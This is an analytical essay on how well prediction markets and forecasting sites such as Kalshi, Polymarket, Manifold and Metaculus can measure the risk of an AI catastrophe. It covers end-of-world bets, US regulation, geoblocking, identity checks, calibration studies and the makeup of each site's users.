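Two people can avoid the payout problem by betting privately, if the optimist pays the pessimist at the start so that the pessimist can spend the money before the world ends. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a bet of this kind. Bryan Caplan, an economist who scoffs at the idea of extinction by AI, gave Greg Colburn $250. If the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030, Colburn will pay back $500, adjusted for inflation. Caplan made a similar bet in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, and says nobody else tried to take up the bet until Colburn did.

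Ignoring interest, Colburn gains on average only if the chance of the world ending by 2030 is above 50%. The terms therefore don't suit even an extremely worried person who puts the chance at 20%. They also amount to a loan at about 19% a year above inflation. Caplan says people who took such pessimism seriously would borrow massively, but most of them could presumably borrow more cheaply from a bank. So the lack of takers is weak evidence about how many people sincerely expect a catastrophe.

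A fair bet for someone who puts the risk at 10% would be $250 now for about $278 later, plus ordinary interest. The optimist earns only the extra $28 for the risk of extinction, and he might need more than that to cover the risk that the pessimist doesn't repay. It would be hard to build a market on such bets, because an exchange would have to recover money from thousands of people who had been free to spend it.

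### What a US exchange may offer

No contract on an AI catastrophe appears to be trading on a regulated US exchange. US law doesn't forbid such a contract by name. Exchanges can list a new contract after self-certifying that it complies with the rules, as the law firm Proskauer explains. However, the CFTC may prohibit a contract involving unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or something similar if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest. Legal 500's *CFTC Moves To Draw The Line Between Event Contracts And Casino-Style Gambling* (2026) sets out this list, which mentions neither AI nor mass death.

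The CFTC's earlier regulation banned five kinds of contract regardless of whether each was against the public interest, according to the law firm Cahill (2026). In June 2026 the agency proposed to replace it. Under the proposal, a contract "involves" an activity if its settlement depends on something that happens within that activity (Lofchie, *CFTC Proposes Public Interest Standard for Prediction-Market Event Contracts*). The agency approved a final rule on 4 December, to take effect 60 days later, The Block reported in *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026).

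It is unclear how this would apply to AI. A contract that paid out if AI killed a tenth of humanity might be triggered by terrorists using AI to make a pathogen, by an AI-driven war, or by an accident involving neither terrorism nor war. The exchange could argue that the contract wasn't about any prohibited activity, and the CFTC could reply that most of the ways it might pay out involved one. It would also be easy to argue that letting people profit from mass death is against the public interest.

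Kalshi would probably refuse to list the contract anyway. The Nation's *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything* reports that Kalshi took $54 million in bets on when Ayatollah Ali Khamenei would lose power in Iran. When air strikes killed him in February 2026, Kalshi said it didn't allow betting on death, cancelled the bets and refunded them. The writer Molly White notes that Kalshi's market on whether Trump would leave office would also settle at the last traded price, rather than pay "yes", if he died. If Kalshi applied either approach to an AI catastrophe, people who predicted it correctly would not receive the promised dollar even if they survived.

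Kalshi contracts can have distant deadlines. Listings collected on Hugging Face include one on who will next lead NATO, which formally closes in 2099 but will presumably settle much sooner. Kalshi's AI contracts are about events that people expect to live through. In early 2026 they covered which company would have the best coding model and what score a model would reach by July, according to Longterm Wiki. The extinction questions in Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* use play money.

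The Kalshi market closest to an AI disaster is on an economic shock. It followed a scenario from Citrini Research in which AI causes high unemployment and a stock-market crash in 2027, and Kalshi reported that traders took the threat more seriously than many AI optimists did. Marginal traders have a reason to correct that price because winners could still collect and spend their money after such a shock. But a forecast of a market crash is weak evidence about the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity.

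## Polymarket: blocked countries and few identity checks

Kalshi is open to Americans and checks the identity of every trader. The international platform of its main rival, Polymarket, refuses new bets from the United States and more than thirty other countries, but lets most people elsewhere trade without proving who they are. Prices for matching contracts on different exchanges tend to be a few percent apart, and the traders' identities are only one of several possible reasons for the gap. If entry rules had a strong effect on prices, the gap between exchanges this different should be wide.

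### Who may trade

An account on the international platform is a wallet that holds digital money on a blockchain, a public record of transactions. According to The Straits Times' *More than 150 Polymarket wallets may have traded on military secrets*, anyone can see what a wallet buys and sells, but its owner stays anonymous.

Polymarket uses a person's internet address to determine their location. Under the rules in force in December 2026, it sorts restricted places into three groups. The table lists the places in each group, according to Polymarket's country list of July 2026.

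| Restriction | Places in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| No trading at all (US sanctions) | Iran, Syria, Cuba, North Korea and three regions of Ukraine |
| Can close existing bets but not open new ones | 30 countries, including the US, the UK, France, Germany, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Russia, and four Canadian provinces |
| The same, but only on Polymarket's own website | Japan, the Netherlands and (for sport only) Malta |

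The list changes quickly. In the version of Polymarket's *Geographic Restrictions* from three weeks earlier, Brazil and Slovakia were still open, Ontario was the only restricted Canadian province, and the Netherlands was under a stricter block. The traders who set a contract's price can therefore change within a month, even though the contract stays the same. For forecasts about AI, the most important exclusions are the US and the UK, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their headquarters there.

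Most traders elsewhere don't have to show any documents. People who choose to complete an identity form can place their computers next to Polymarket's main servers, which makes their trades faster. BeInCrypto's *Polymarket is Blocking VPN Access With KYC* reports that the company has also demanded identification from some traders with positions of a million dollars or more. So the verified traders are mostly people who need speed or trade large sums, and they may bet quite differently from everyone else.

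Polymarket also runs a separate platform for Americans, which must verify its customers' identities, as Kalshi does, because the CFTC regulates it. It opened to a small group of testers in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025). A "Polymarket price" can come from either platform, and the two have different pools of traders. The figures below are for the international platform.

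### From the 2022 settlement to a new inquiry

The CFTC's *In the Matter of Blockratize, Inc. d/b/a Polymarket.com* alleged that Polymarket had been breaking US law since at least June 2020. The company settled in 2022 and agreed to stop offering its markets to US users. US-based traders later told Bloomberg News that they were betting on the presidential election anyway (*Traders Defying US Ban Embrace Polymarket With Election Bets*, 2024). The CFTC and the Justice Department investigated, then closed their inquiries in July 2025 without bringing charges.

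In May 2026, The Information reported that Polymarket had begun asking customers for passports and proof of residence and offering faster trading in return, according to PYMNTS's *Polymarket Debuts New ID Verification Measures for Customers*. Until then, customers had needed only an email address to register. The same day, a Polymarket vice-president, Josh Stevens, denied that checks would become mandatory for everyone. He said that only testers of a new product would need them and that the existing site would add none (ForkLog, 2026). The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a company can encourage identity checks without requiring them, and Polymarket's December rules fit this reading.

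Governments also restrict access to Polymarket. In August a South Korean regulator ordered a domestic block (Dawson, 2026, *Polymarket blocked in South Korea for facilitating illegal gambling*). Spain had earlier told internet providers to block Polymarket and Kalshi while it investigated them (Gizmodo, *Polymarket Cracks Down on VPN Users as Legal Pressure Intensifies*). Neither country was on Polymarket's July list, so that list alone doesn't show who can trade.

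According to The Block's *ESMA says major prediction platforms lack EU authorization* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority said in September that the largest prediction markets lack the authorisation they generally need to sell such contracts in the EU. It also asked why Polymarket and Kalshi block only some member states. Polymarket's July list fully restricted six of the 27 member states, though those six hold well over half of the EU's population.

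On 27 October Reuters reported that the CFTC was again investigating whether Polymarket had done enough to keep Americans out. The agency is asking, among other things, how the company determines where customers are. A source said the investigation focused on past controls, which Polymarket says it has since revamped. The inquiry has produced no public finding.

### How many Americans remain

Shana Bautista, Polymarket's head of investigations, told Reuters in August that Americans getting round the restrictions was not "a really prevalent issue". A month earlier, the blockchain data firm Allium had published an estimate that seems to contradict her. In *US-linked wallets are the biggest political crowd on Polymarket despite being geoblocked*, Denk and Shehdula found that Americans had traded more in political markets over the previous year than people from any other country. CoinDesk's *Americans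 traded $571 million on Polymarket politic bets despite U.S. ban* (2026) gives the totals as $571 million for the US and $422 million for Hong Kong, which came second.

Allium infers a wallet's country from its behaviour on the blockchain, and it could do so for only about 6% of the wallets in political markets. The ranking could therefore be biased in the same way as a survey with a low response rate. The US total is 1.35 times Hong Kong's, but the two countries traded the same amount if a dollar traded from the US was 1.35 times as likely as one from Hong Kong to pass through a wallet that Allium could place. Some of the country labels may also be wrong. The totals are in notional value, which usually counts each contract at its full payout, so a person who buys a $1 contract for 5 cents adds $1 to the total.

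We can learn even less from Allium's report about what share of all traders are American. If a quarter of the wallets it could place were American, the share of all wallets could be anywhere from 1.5% to 95.5%, depending on the 94% it couldn't place. The largest national group could also be small, since in a pool spread over a hundred countries it might hold a twentieth of the money. So the company and Allium could both be right, particularly as Allium's figures mostly cover an earlier period.

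Still, there is good evidence that people in the US trade on Polymarket despite the block. The $571 million covers only wallets with a known country, so unless many labels are wrong, the real US total is higher. Indirect methods like Allium's are also common in finance research, according to Charles Martineau, a finance professor who has studied Polymarket. He was commenting on another estimate of US trading in WIRED's *Americans Are Trading Billions of Dollars on Polymarket’s Banned Offshore Platform* (2026). Polymarket also has an interest in calling the problem small while a regulator is investigating it.

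### What a leaky block does to a price

If the price is roughly an average of beliefs weighted by money, then a complete block on a group changes it by

$$\text{change in price} = -\,w \times d$$

where *w* is the group's share of the money and *d* is how much higher its average belief is than everyone else's. According to CoinDesk, Americans at one point had 53% of their volume on a US invasion of Iran, compared with 26% for the rest of the market. Volume isn't belief, but if those figures were average beliefs, *d* would be 27 points. Shutting out the Americans completely would then lower the price by 2.7 points if they held a tenth of the money, and by 8.1 points if they held three tenths. Marginal traders might undo some of this change.

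The Americans who get past the block are those willing to break the platform's rules, and they may also take bigger risks with their bets. That could be one reason for the 53%, though Americans may simply have known more, or felt more strongly, about a war involving their own country.

Traders with US links showed no sign of knowing more than others in general. On settled markets, their wallets had backed the winner 81.9% of the time, and other wallets 80.3%. This is a weak test of skill, because someone who always buys favourites at 80 cents will be right about 80% of the time and make no money. CoinDesk's other finding, that returns were nearly identical, is better evidence. If it holds for other subjects, removing the traders with US links would change who takes part without making prices much more or less accurate.

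### Wallets are not people

Without identity data, researchers can count accounts but not people. If one person splits 120 trades evenly among three wallets, the records show three traders who made 40 trades each. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) acknowledges that some people may run several accounts. The median account in the study made 46 trades in six weeks, with an average trade of $6.50.

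That median probably overstates how active a typical account is. Pew took the 4,000 most recent trades on each of ten busy events and followed the accounts that had made them, so someone who trades a hundred times a day was much more likely to be included than someone who trades once a month. Even in this sample, a quarter of the accounts made fewer than ten trades, while 11% made at least a thousand.

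The uncertainty matters most when a few accounts do most of the trading. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* counts 39,820 wallets that bet on that year's congressional races. The top 1%, about 400 wallets, accounted for 68% of the trading volume, and ten wallets accounted for 17%. If one firm owned all ten, outsiders could not tell that they belonged to a single participant.

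The title overstates what these figures show, though. The ten wallets bet on 426 of the 470 seats, and it is unlikely that anyone had an informed opinion about that many races. The wallets may belong to automated traders that, like many of Kalshi's heaviest traders, profit from small price differences. Thin trading is a more serious worry, since four fifths of these markets had fewer than 100 wallets.

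The country of about 94% of political wallets is unknown, which also rules out raking by country, the kind of correction that the Forecasting Research Institute applied to LEAP. Even if every trader's country were known, reweighting would still require knowing each trader's probability. A survey respondent gives one, but a person who buys at 40 cents reveals only that she probably thinks the chance is above 40%, not how far above.

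### Anonymous insiders

Anonymity might also make some prices more accurate, by letting people trade on secret information. The same non-profit group, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, looked for wallets that placed large bets on unlikely outcomes within an hour. It found 152 that had been exceptionally successful in military markets, winning 97.2% of the time and making $8 million between them. The group suspects that they traded on US military secrets, but says luck is possible. The researchers picked these wallets partly for their success, which makes the win rate weaker evidence of insider trading. In April, US prosecutors charged a soldier with using secret information to make $400,000 on the platform. He has pleaded not guilty.

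If insiders do trade on Polymarket, its prices reflect information that an exchange with identity checks would probably exclude. The same could happen with a contract on AI, since staff at AI laboratories would risk less by trading on inside knowledge from an anonymous wallet than under their own names. Their trades might be illegal and would not make the price more representative of AI researchers, but they could make it more accurate.

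### Prices for the same event

Economists expect two contracts with the same payout to cost the same, because a gap offers a guaranteed profit. If "yes" costs 58 cents on one exchange and 61 on another, a trader can buy "yes" on the first and "no" on the second for 39 cents. She spends 97 cents and receives $1 whatever happens, for a gain of 3 cents before fees. Such trades, called arbitrage, should push the two prices together.

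Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, studied more than 100,000 events at ten exchanges between 2018 and 2025. Only about 6% of the events appeared on more than one exchange at once. Prices for equivalent contracts differed by 2–4% on average after allowing for trading costs, even in busy markets. That is much smaller than the eightfold gap between AI experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of extinction. The comparison isn't quite fair, because most contracts settle within months and traders can watch prices on the other exchanges.

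A difference in wording is one of several things that can cause or prolong such a gap. Kalshi and Polymarket both offer a contract on the highest temperature in New York, but Kalshi's depends on a weather station in Central Park and Polymarket's on one at LaGuardia Airport, so the prices can differ even if traders agree about the weather. Wording can be unclear even on a single exchange. Bloomberg Law reported that traders bet more than $59 million on whether Polymarket's US platform would launch in 2025, then argued over whether opening it to a few testers counted. A contract on whether AI "caused" a catastrophe would leave far more room for argument, and two exchanges might well settle it differently.

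Fees also reduce the gain. If the trader in the example pays 2 cents in fees, a 3-cent gap earns her only a cent, and she will ignore any gap under 2 cents. Her money is also tied up until both contracts settle, because she can't cancel a bet on one exchange against a bet on another. If she could earn 3% a year elsewhere and neither exchange pays interest, she needs a gap of more than 2.9 cents to be sure of coming out ahead on a contract with a year to run, and more than 89 cents on one that runs until the end of 2100. Prices for the 2100 contract could imply a 5% chance of AI catastrophe on one exchange and 50% on another, and traders would still earn more by investing elsewhere than by holding opposite bets until the end.

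Entry rules also reduce the number of people who can trade on both exchanges. An American may trade on Kalshi but not on Polymarket's international platform, so she can't legally buy on one and sell on the other. A geographic block can therefore keep two prices apart even if the people on both sides of it hold the same range of views.

Gebele and Matthes attribute the price gaps to obstacles like these, not to disagreement about the events. The obstacles explain why a gap persists but don't fully explain why it appears, since contracts with identical wording and fees would start at the same price if the traders on each exchange thought alike. Some of the 2–4% may well come from differences between the exchanges' traders.

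### Do events priced at 60% happen 60% of the time?

A forecast is well calibrated if events priced at 60 cents happen 60% of the time, and so on for other prices. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured this with 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. If *p* is the price and *P* the actual frequency, he fits

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If *a* is zero and *b* is 1, prices match how often outcomes happen. If *b* is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so favourites are too cheap and unlikely outcomes too expensive. The table shows *b* for the three subjects with enough trades on both exchanges. Each figure is an average over the same seven time ranges, which run from three hours to more than a month before settlement.

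| | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.61 | 1.45 |
| Sport | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.12 | 1.06 |

Political prices on both exchanges were too close to 50 cents. If *a* is zero, political events priced at 60 cents happened about 66% of the time on Kalshi and 64% on Polymarket. Kalshi, which checks everyone's identity, did slightly worse in all three subjects.

This is weak evidence that identity checks harm a forecast, and Le calls his results descriptive rather than causal. The two exchanges didn't offer the same contracts, and his Kalshi data start almost two years earlier. Polymarket also had about nine times as many political trades, so its prices may be better because more people trade there. Many contracts depend on the same election, so a few surprising results can change *b* substantially. Le estimates that about half of the variation in *b* across Kalshi's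 subjects, time ranges and trade sizes is noise. His results more firmly support the conclusion that Polymarket is about as well calibrated as Kalshi despite having few identity checks.

In Kalshi's political markets, large trades took place at prices further from the actual frequencies than small trades did. *b* was 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract. This doesn't fit well with the idea that large traders are better informed and correct the errors of small ones, although Le doesn't claim to know the cause. On Polymarket, the same difference was too uncertain to rely on.

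His results are of limited use for catastrophes, because he left out trades below 5 cents or above 95, and most forecasts of extinction by AI are 5% or lower. Across all subjects on Kalshi, the average *b* was 1.32 for trades more than a month before settlement. At that value, an event priced at 5 cents happens about 2% of the time. If the pattern held for decades and for events without precedent, which nobody has tested, a market price would overstate the risk of an AI catastrophe.

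Neither Le nor Gebele and Matthes isolate the effect of identity checks. Kalshi and Polymarket differ in the countries they serve, contracts, fees and size as well as in their identity checks, so comparing them can't separate the effects of these differences. A better test would compare prices before and after one exchange introduced mandatory checks, with another exchange's prices for the same events as a control. Comparing Polymarket's verified and unverified traders would be a weaker test, because many traders verified their identity to trade faster.

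## Manifold and Metaculus: open sites and one verified side market

For about six months, Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, ran selected questions in two versions on the same page. Almost anyone could trade in one version, while the other was open only to identity-checked residents of most US states. Comparing the two versions comes closer to isolating the effect of identity checks than comparing Kalshi with Polymarket does. Metaculus, the other large open site, combines probabilities entered by its users instead of running a market.

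### One question, two prices

Anyone with a Google or Apple account can join Manifold in under a minute and start with 1,000 mana, its play money. In September 2024 the company added sweepcash, which winners could redeem for roughly a dollar per unit. It ended sweepcash on 28 March 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Manifold (prediction market)*.

Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ* limited sweepcash to adults in 46 US states. It excluded people in Delaware, Idaho, Michigan, Washington state, the District of Columbia and other countries. Traders had to give their full legal name, date of birth, phone number and address, and some had to upload proof of where they lived.

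| | Play-money version | Sweepcash version |
|---|---|---|
| Who could trade | Anyone with an account | Verified adults in 46 US states |
| Winnings | No cash value | Redeemable for dollars |
| Who decided the outcome | Usually the question's creator | Manifold's staff |
| Counted towards Manifold's leagues | Yes | No |

Comparing the two versions' prices is close to an experiment on entry rules, because the versions shared a question, a description and a comment thread. Traders in both could read the same arguments at the same time. Differences in wording can't explain a gap between the prices, though they can for Kalshi's and Polymarket's temperature contracts.

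Comparing the sweepcash and mana markets doesn't isolate the effect of who took part, mainly because the stakes changed too. A trader might bet more carefully with sweepcash than with mana, or not bother to correct a small error when the most she could gain was a few dollars. Traders could withdraw only what they won when a question settled. Many marginal traders make their money by buying at a wrong price and selling once it recovers, and they couldn't withdraw those profits directly. The sweepcash version probably had fewer traders as well. Manifold's chief executive, Stephen Grugett, told investors that usage had fallen short of expectations and that the second currency had made the site confusing.

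Other features of the design would hide an effect of the entry rule. Verified Americans could trade in both versions, so the two groups of traders overlapped. Everyone could see both prices by switching tabs, and a sweepcash trader with no firm view might have copied the price from the busier play-money market. Similar prices would therefore be weak evidence that the entry rule made no difference. A large gap would be more informative, if traders expected the creator and the staff to settle the question the same way.

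Staff also favoured questions with clear criteria, broad appeal and early deadlines. A question about extinction by 2100 would have been a poor candidate.

### How to compare the pairs

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the paired prices. On Manifold, an undergraduate described a related thesis plan to match at least 150 of the site's play-money questions with Polymarket contracts that had identical criteria and compare their accuracy. But that would again mix the effects of identity, country and stakes with those of all the other differences between the two companies.

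The closest published work is *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), by the economists Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi. To measure manipulation, they placed random bets on 817 Manifold markets and tracked how long the effect on the price lasted, then ran a follow-up with sweepcash. Their registered plan for the follow-up also includes a useful estimate of how much Manifold's prices fluctuate.

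A comparison of the pairs would start by reading both prices at the same moment, since news that arrives between two readings would look like disagreement. If *m* is the play-money price and *s* the sweepcash price, the gap in log-odds is

$$d = \ln\frac{m}{1-m} - \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Doubling a small risk is a large disagreement, and log-odds measure it as one. Prices of 1% and 2% are 0.70 apart on this scale, while 50% and 51% are 0.04 apart, although both pairs differ by one percentage point.

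The analyst then needs to know how large *d* would be if the two pools agreed. In the earlier play-money experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi found that a week's unexplained movement in a price had a standard deviation of about 7.4 points, or 0.3 in log-odds for a price near 50%. If both versions wobbled by that much independently, the typical gap would be

$$\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.42$$

or about 10 points near 50%, with no disagreement between the pools at all. This is probably too pessimistic for prices read at the same moment, because some of a week's movement is a response to news that reaches both versions. On the other hand, a thinly traded sweepcash version might have been noisier than the play-money markets in the experiment.

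Real disagreement would show up as extra variation. If *σ* stands for the noise in each version, the spread of true differences between the pools is *τ*, where

$$\tau^2 = \operatorname{Var}(d) - \sigma_m^2 - \sigma_s^2$$

Suppose the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.5. Then *τ*² is 0.25 − 0.18 = 0.07, and *τ* is about 0.26, or between 6 and 7 points near 50%. To tell which way the verified pool leans, the analyst must also align the questions so that, for instance, a higher price always means faster AI progress. Otherwise the positive and negative gaps cancel. With 100 pairs and noise of 0.42, an average gap of more than about 0.08 (two points near 50%) would be unlikely by chance.

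Even a clear gap would not show whether the stakes mattered. Manifold could use its own records to compare everyone's mana bets with those of verified Americans, which would show the effect of who was betting, and then compare verified Americans' mana bets with their sweepcash bets to see the effect of what they could win.

Comparing accuracy would be harder because the scheme ended early. According to a closing notice in Manifold's *Sweepstakes are here*, only sweepcash markets due to close before 3 March 2025 stayed open and settled as usual. Staff settled the rest part-way between yes and no, while the play-money versions continued. So both prices can be scored against a real outcome only on short-term questions.

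### How a few people can set the number

On Manifold, a new bet first meets any standing offers from other users. A program called an automated market maker takes the remainder and raises the price as people buy. In a simple market maker of this kind, the pool starts with *L* "yes" shares and *L* "no" shares at a price of 50%. A trader who spends *x* on "yes" moves the odds from 1 to

$$\left(1 + \frac{x}{L}\right)^2$$

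If *L* is 100, spending 100 mana moves the price from 50% to 80%. If *L* is 1,000, the same bet moves it only to 55%. (Manifold's own program is more elaborate.) The price on a question with little trading can therefore be close to the last bettor's opinion.

Other traders can push the price back, but they may be slow. In Rasooly and Rozzi's first experiment, random bets pushed one group of markets up and another down. Their figures imply that about half of the resulting gap remained a week later. The markets had all had at least some trading in the previous day.

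Experienced traders also have far more to bet with. Bayesian Investor, a blog by someone who trades on Manifold, describes how competent people who stay a long time build up enough mana to dominate newcomers. Loans add to their advantage. In Manifold's example, a subscriber with 100,000 mana in net holdings can borrow another 200,000, which gives her as much buying power as 300 new users have when they join. Manifold caps the loan she can use on any one question at 5% of her net holdings. This concentration improves accuracy if the rich traders got rich by forecasting well, but their record comes from settled questions, few of which can have been much like human extinction.

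Metaculus combines forecasts using a median, which limits any one person's influence, and gives recent forecasts more weight, which favours people who keep coming back. If 100 people put a risk at 1% three years ago and 40 people put it at 10% this month, the ordinary median is 1%. If each old forecast counts for only a fifth of a new one, the old forecasts have a total weight of 20 and the new ones 40, so the median becomes 10%. The people who return to update a question about AI presumably follow the subject closely, and they may both know more and worry more than those who left.

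*Manifold Markets isn't very good*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Metaculus as weighting forecasters by their past performance. That weighting would change the aggregate produced by the same forecasts, so anyone quoting a Metaculus figure should also give the method.

The same few people can still forecast on a great many Metaculus questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* criticised the site's points system for rewarding this. In the hour a careful forecaster spends on one question, a careless one can enter quick guesses on 360. On the question it examined, an excellent forecast earned only about four times as many points as a lazy one, so the careless forecaster would earn about 90 times as many points overall. A median counts each forecaster once per question, but a bias shared by frequent users would affect hundreds of questions.

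Duplicate accounts would distort a median and a market price differently. A person with three accounts gets three entries in a median. In a market, splitting a fixed sum between three accounts doesn't change that person's influence on the price, but Manifold gives each new account free mana, and another 1,000 for verifying a phone number.

### Who uses the sites

Manifold's users include people whom surveys of AI researchers tend to miss. Grugett told investors in a letter that a "significant fraction" of active users came from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Jane Street and Bridgewater. He gave no percentage, and he was presenting the users as an asset the company hoped to sell to recruiters. He also said that Manifold planned to become the leading site for AI forecasting and would focus on attracting people from technology and finance, because broader outreach "could dilute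 our user base". Manifold may therefore have deliberately made its pool of users less representative since the letter.

In a Manifold discussion about why so many of the site's popular questions concern AI, one user said that many early members had come from LessWrong, a website where AI risk is a central topic. LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was also an active Manifold user.

*Survey Results Pt. 4*, by the user plasmabloggin, supports the connection. Most of the survey's questions drew about 150 answers. On Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two from someone who has predicted the choice, 129 people chose one box and 13 chose two. LessWrong's readers mostly favour one box, while professional philosophers are split, with slightly more for two. Nine respondents expected a superintelligence or some other advanced technology to resurrect them after death, more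 than expected any other kind of afterlife.

The survey is less helpful on ordinary demographics. plasmabloggin found more Democrats relative to Republicans than expected, and a more lopsided gender ratio than in an earlier survey of Manifold users. Surveys of the same site can easily differ in this way if different people choose to answer.

We have less evidence about who uses Metaculus. A staff member who posts as christian announced a user survey, the first in nearly three years, and promised to share what the company learned. Even a good survey would describe all the site's visitors, and the people who forecast AI catastrophe are probably a more engaged subset.

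### One person, several probabilities

Manifold has no single forecast of AI catastrophe, because anyone can write a question and choose its deadline and criteria. On Manifold or Metaculus, the same user could give different probabilities depending on a question's deadline and conditions, as some answers to plasmabloggin's open question about AI alignment show. One respondent put the existential threat at 20% before 2040 and 50% before 2100. Another put extinction at about 20% if transformative AI exists, and gave a 95% chance that it will, which makes about 19% overall. A third put the risk at about 50% without serious work on alignment, but about 35% after accounting for the chance that such work succeeds.

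On Manifold, the question's creator normally judges whether AI "caused" a catastrophe. Some questions instead settle at their closing price, a practice plasmabloggin calls "dark and forbidden". Traders on these questions profit by guessing what other traders will do, so the price is a poor measure of anyone's view of the risk.

The two sites would also produce different numbers even if their users and question wording were identical. A worried Metaculus user can enter 20% without staking anything. Manifold bets in mana have the same payout and lock-up problems as a real-money catastrophe contract, although daily interest-free loans ease the lock-up. Bayesian Investor cites a question on whether medicine would master head transplants within ten years, which stood at 7%. Betting against it looked almost certain to win, but the return was less than 1% a year. He thinks the market maker starts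 every question at 50%, and that too few people visit the obscure ones to bring the probability down. The probability on a neglected extinction question could be too high for the same reason, even if every user thought the risk negligible.

For these reasons, a gap of a few points between a Manifold price and a Metaculus median is very weak evidence about their users. The comparison is fairer if both questions have the same outcome, deadline and conditions, and if trading has moved the Manifold price well away from where it started.

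### Do the users lean towards doom?

About 120 people answered plasmabloggin's question about AI alignment, and ten volunteered a probability of doom, extinction or something similar. At the longest deadline each person gave, their answers ranged from 2% to 90%, with a median of 27%. The median for extinction or disempowerment was 5% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey and 10% in its December 2024 survey. But people with a striking number in mind are more likely to volunteer one, and if the other 110 would mostly have said 5%, the median for the whole group would be 5%. Many written answers dismissed the risk or called it exaggerated. plasmabloggin thought most respondents took the problem seriously and disagreed about how likely the worst outcome was.

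Still, the LessWrong connection probably biases users' estimates of the risk upward, at least on Manifold. *Manifold Markets isn't very good* argues that biases needn't cancel out on a site whose users are so alike. Prices may be less biased than opinions, because sceptical traders can win mana by betting against worried ones, though they would have to wait a long time for a payout on extinction questions.

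Defenders of both sites would answer that a forecaster's record matters more than where they heard about AI. Manifold's record is good. Rasooly and Rozzi call its markets "remarkably well-calibrated", with accuracy comparable to that of traditional prediction markets. The company claims, for example on the page for its question *Polymarket legally accessible to US citizens before December 31, 2025*, that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* found that Manifold questions with more forecasts were not clearly more accurate.

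That reply is strong for next year's elections but weak for extinction. An error of 4 percentage points is small when the forecast is 50%, but when the forecast is 3%, the error is larger than the forecast itself. An average over all subjects can also hide a bias in one of them. If a site overstated the chance of AI events by 9 points on a tenth of its questions and understated everything else by 1 point, its errors would average to zero. Every extinction question whose deadline has passed must have resolved as "no", whatever the risk was, so people who gave lower numbers always score better on those questions.

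A record of forecasts about smaller AI harms alone would be more relevant. Suppose the sites had 200 settled questions on whether some harm from AI would occur, with an average forecast of 30%, and 44 of the harms (22%) occurred. Chance would account for a difference of about 3 points either way if the questions were independent, so an excess of 8 points would be fair evidence that the users are too quick to expect harm. If 30% or more had occurred, the charge of alarmism would be much weaker for short-range questions, and there would be some reason to trust the LessWrong readers among the users on AI. The 2022 tournament is a reason not to extend that trust to forecasts for 2100, since its participants' short-range accuracy was almost unrelated to their long-run estimates.
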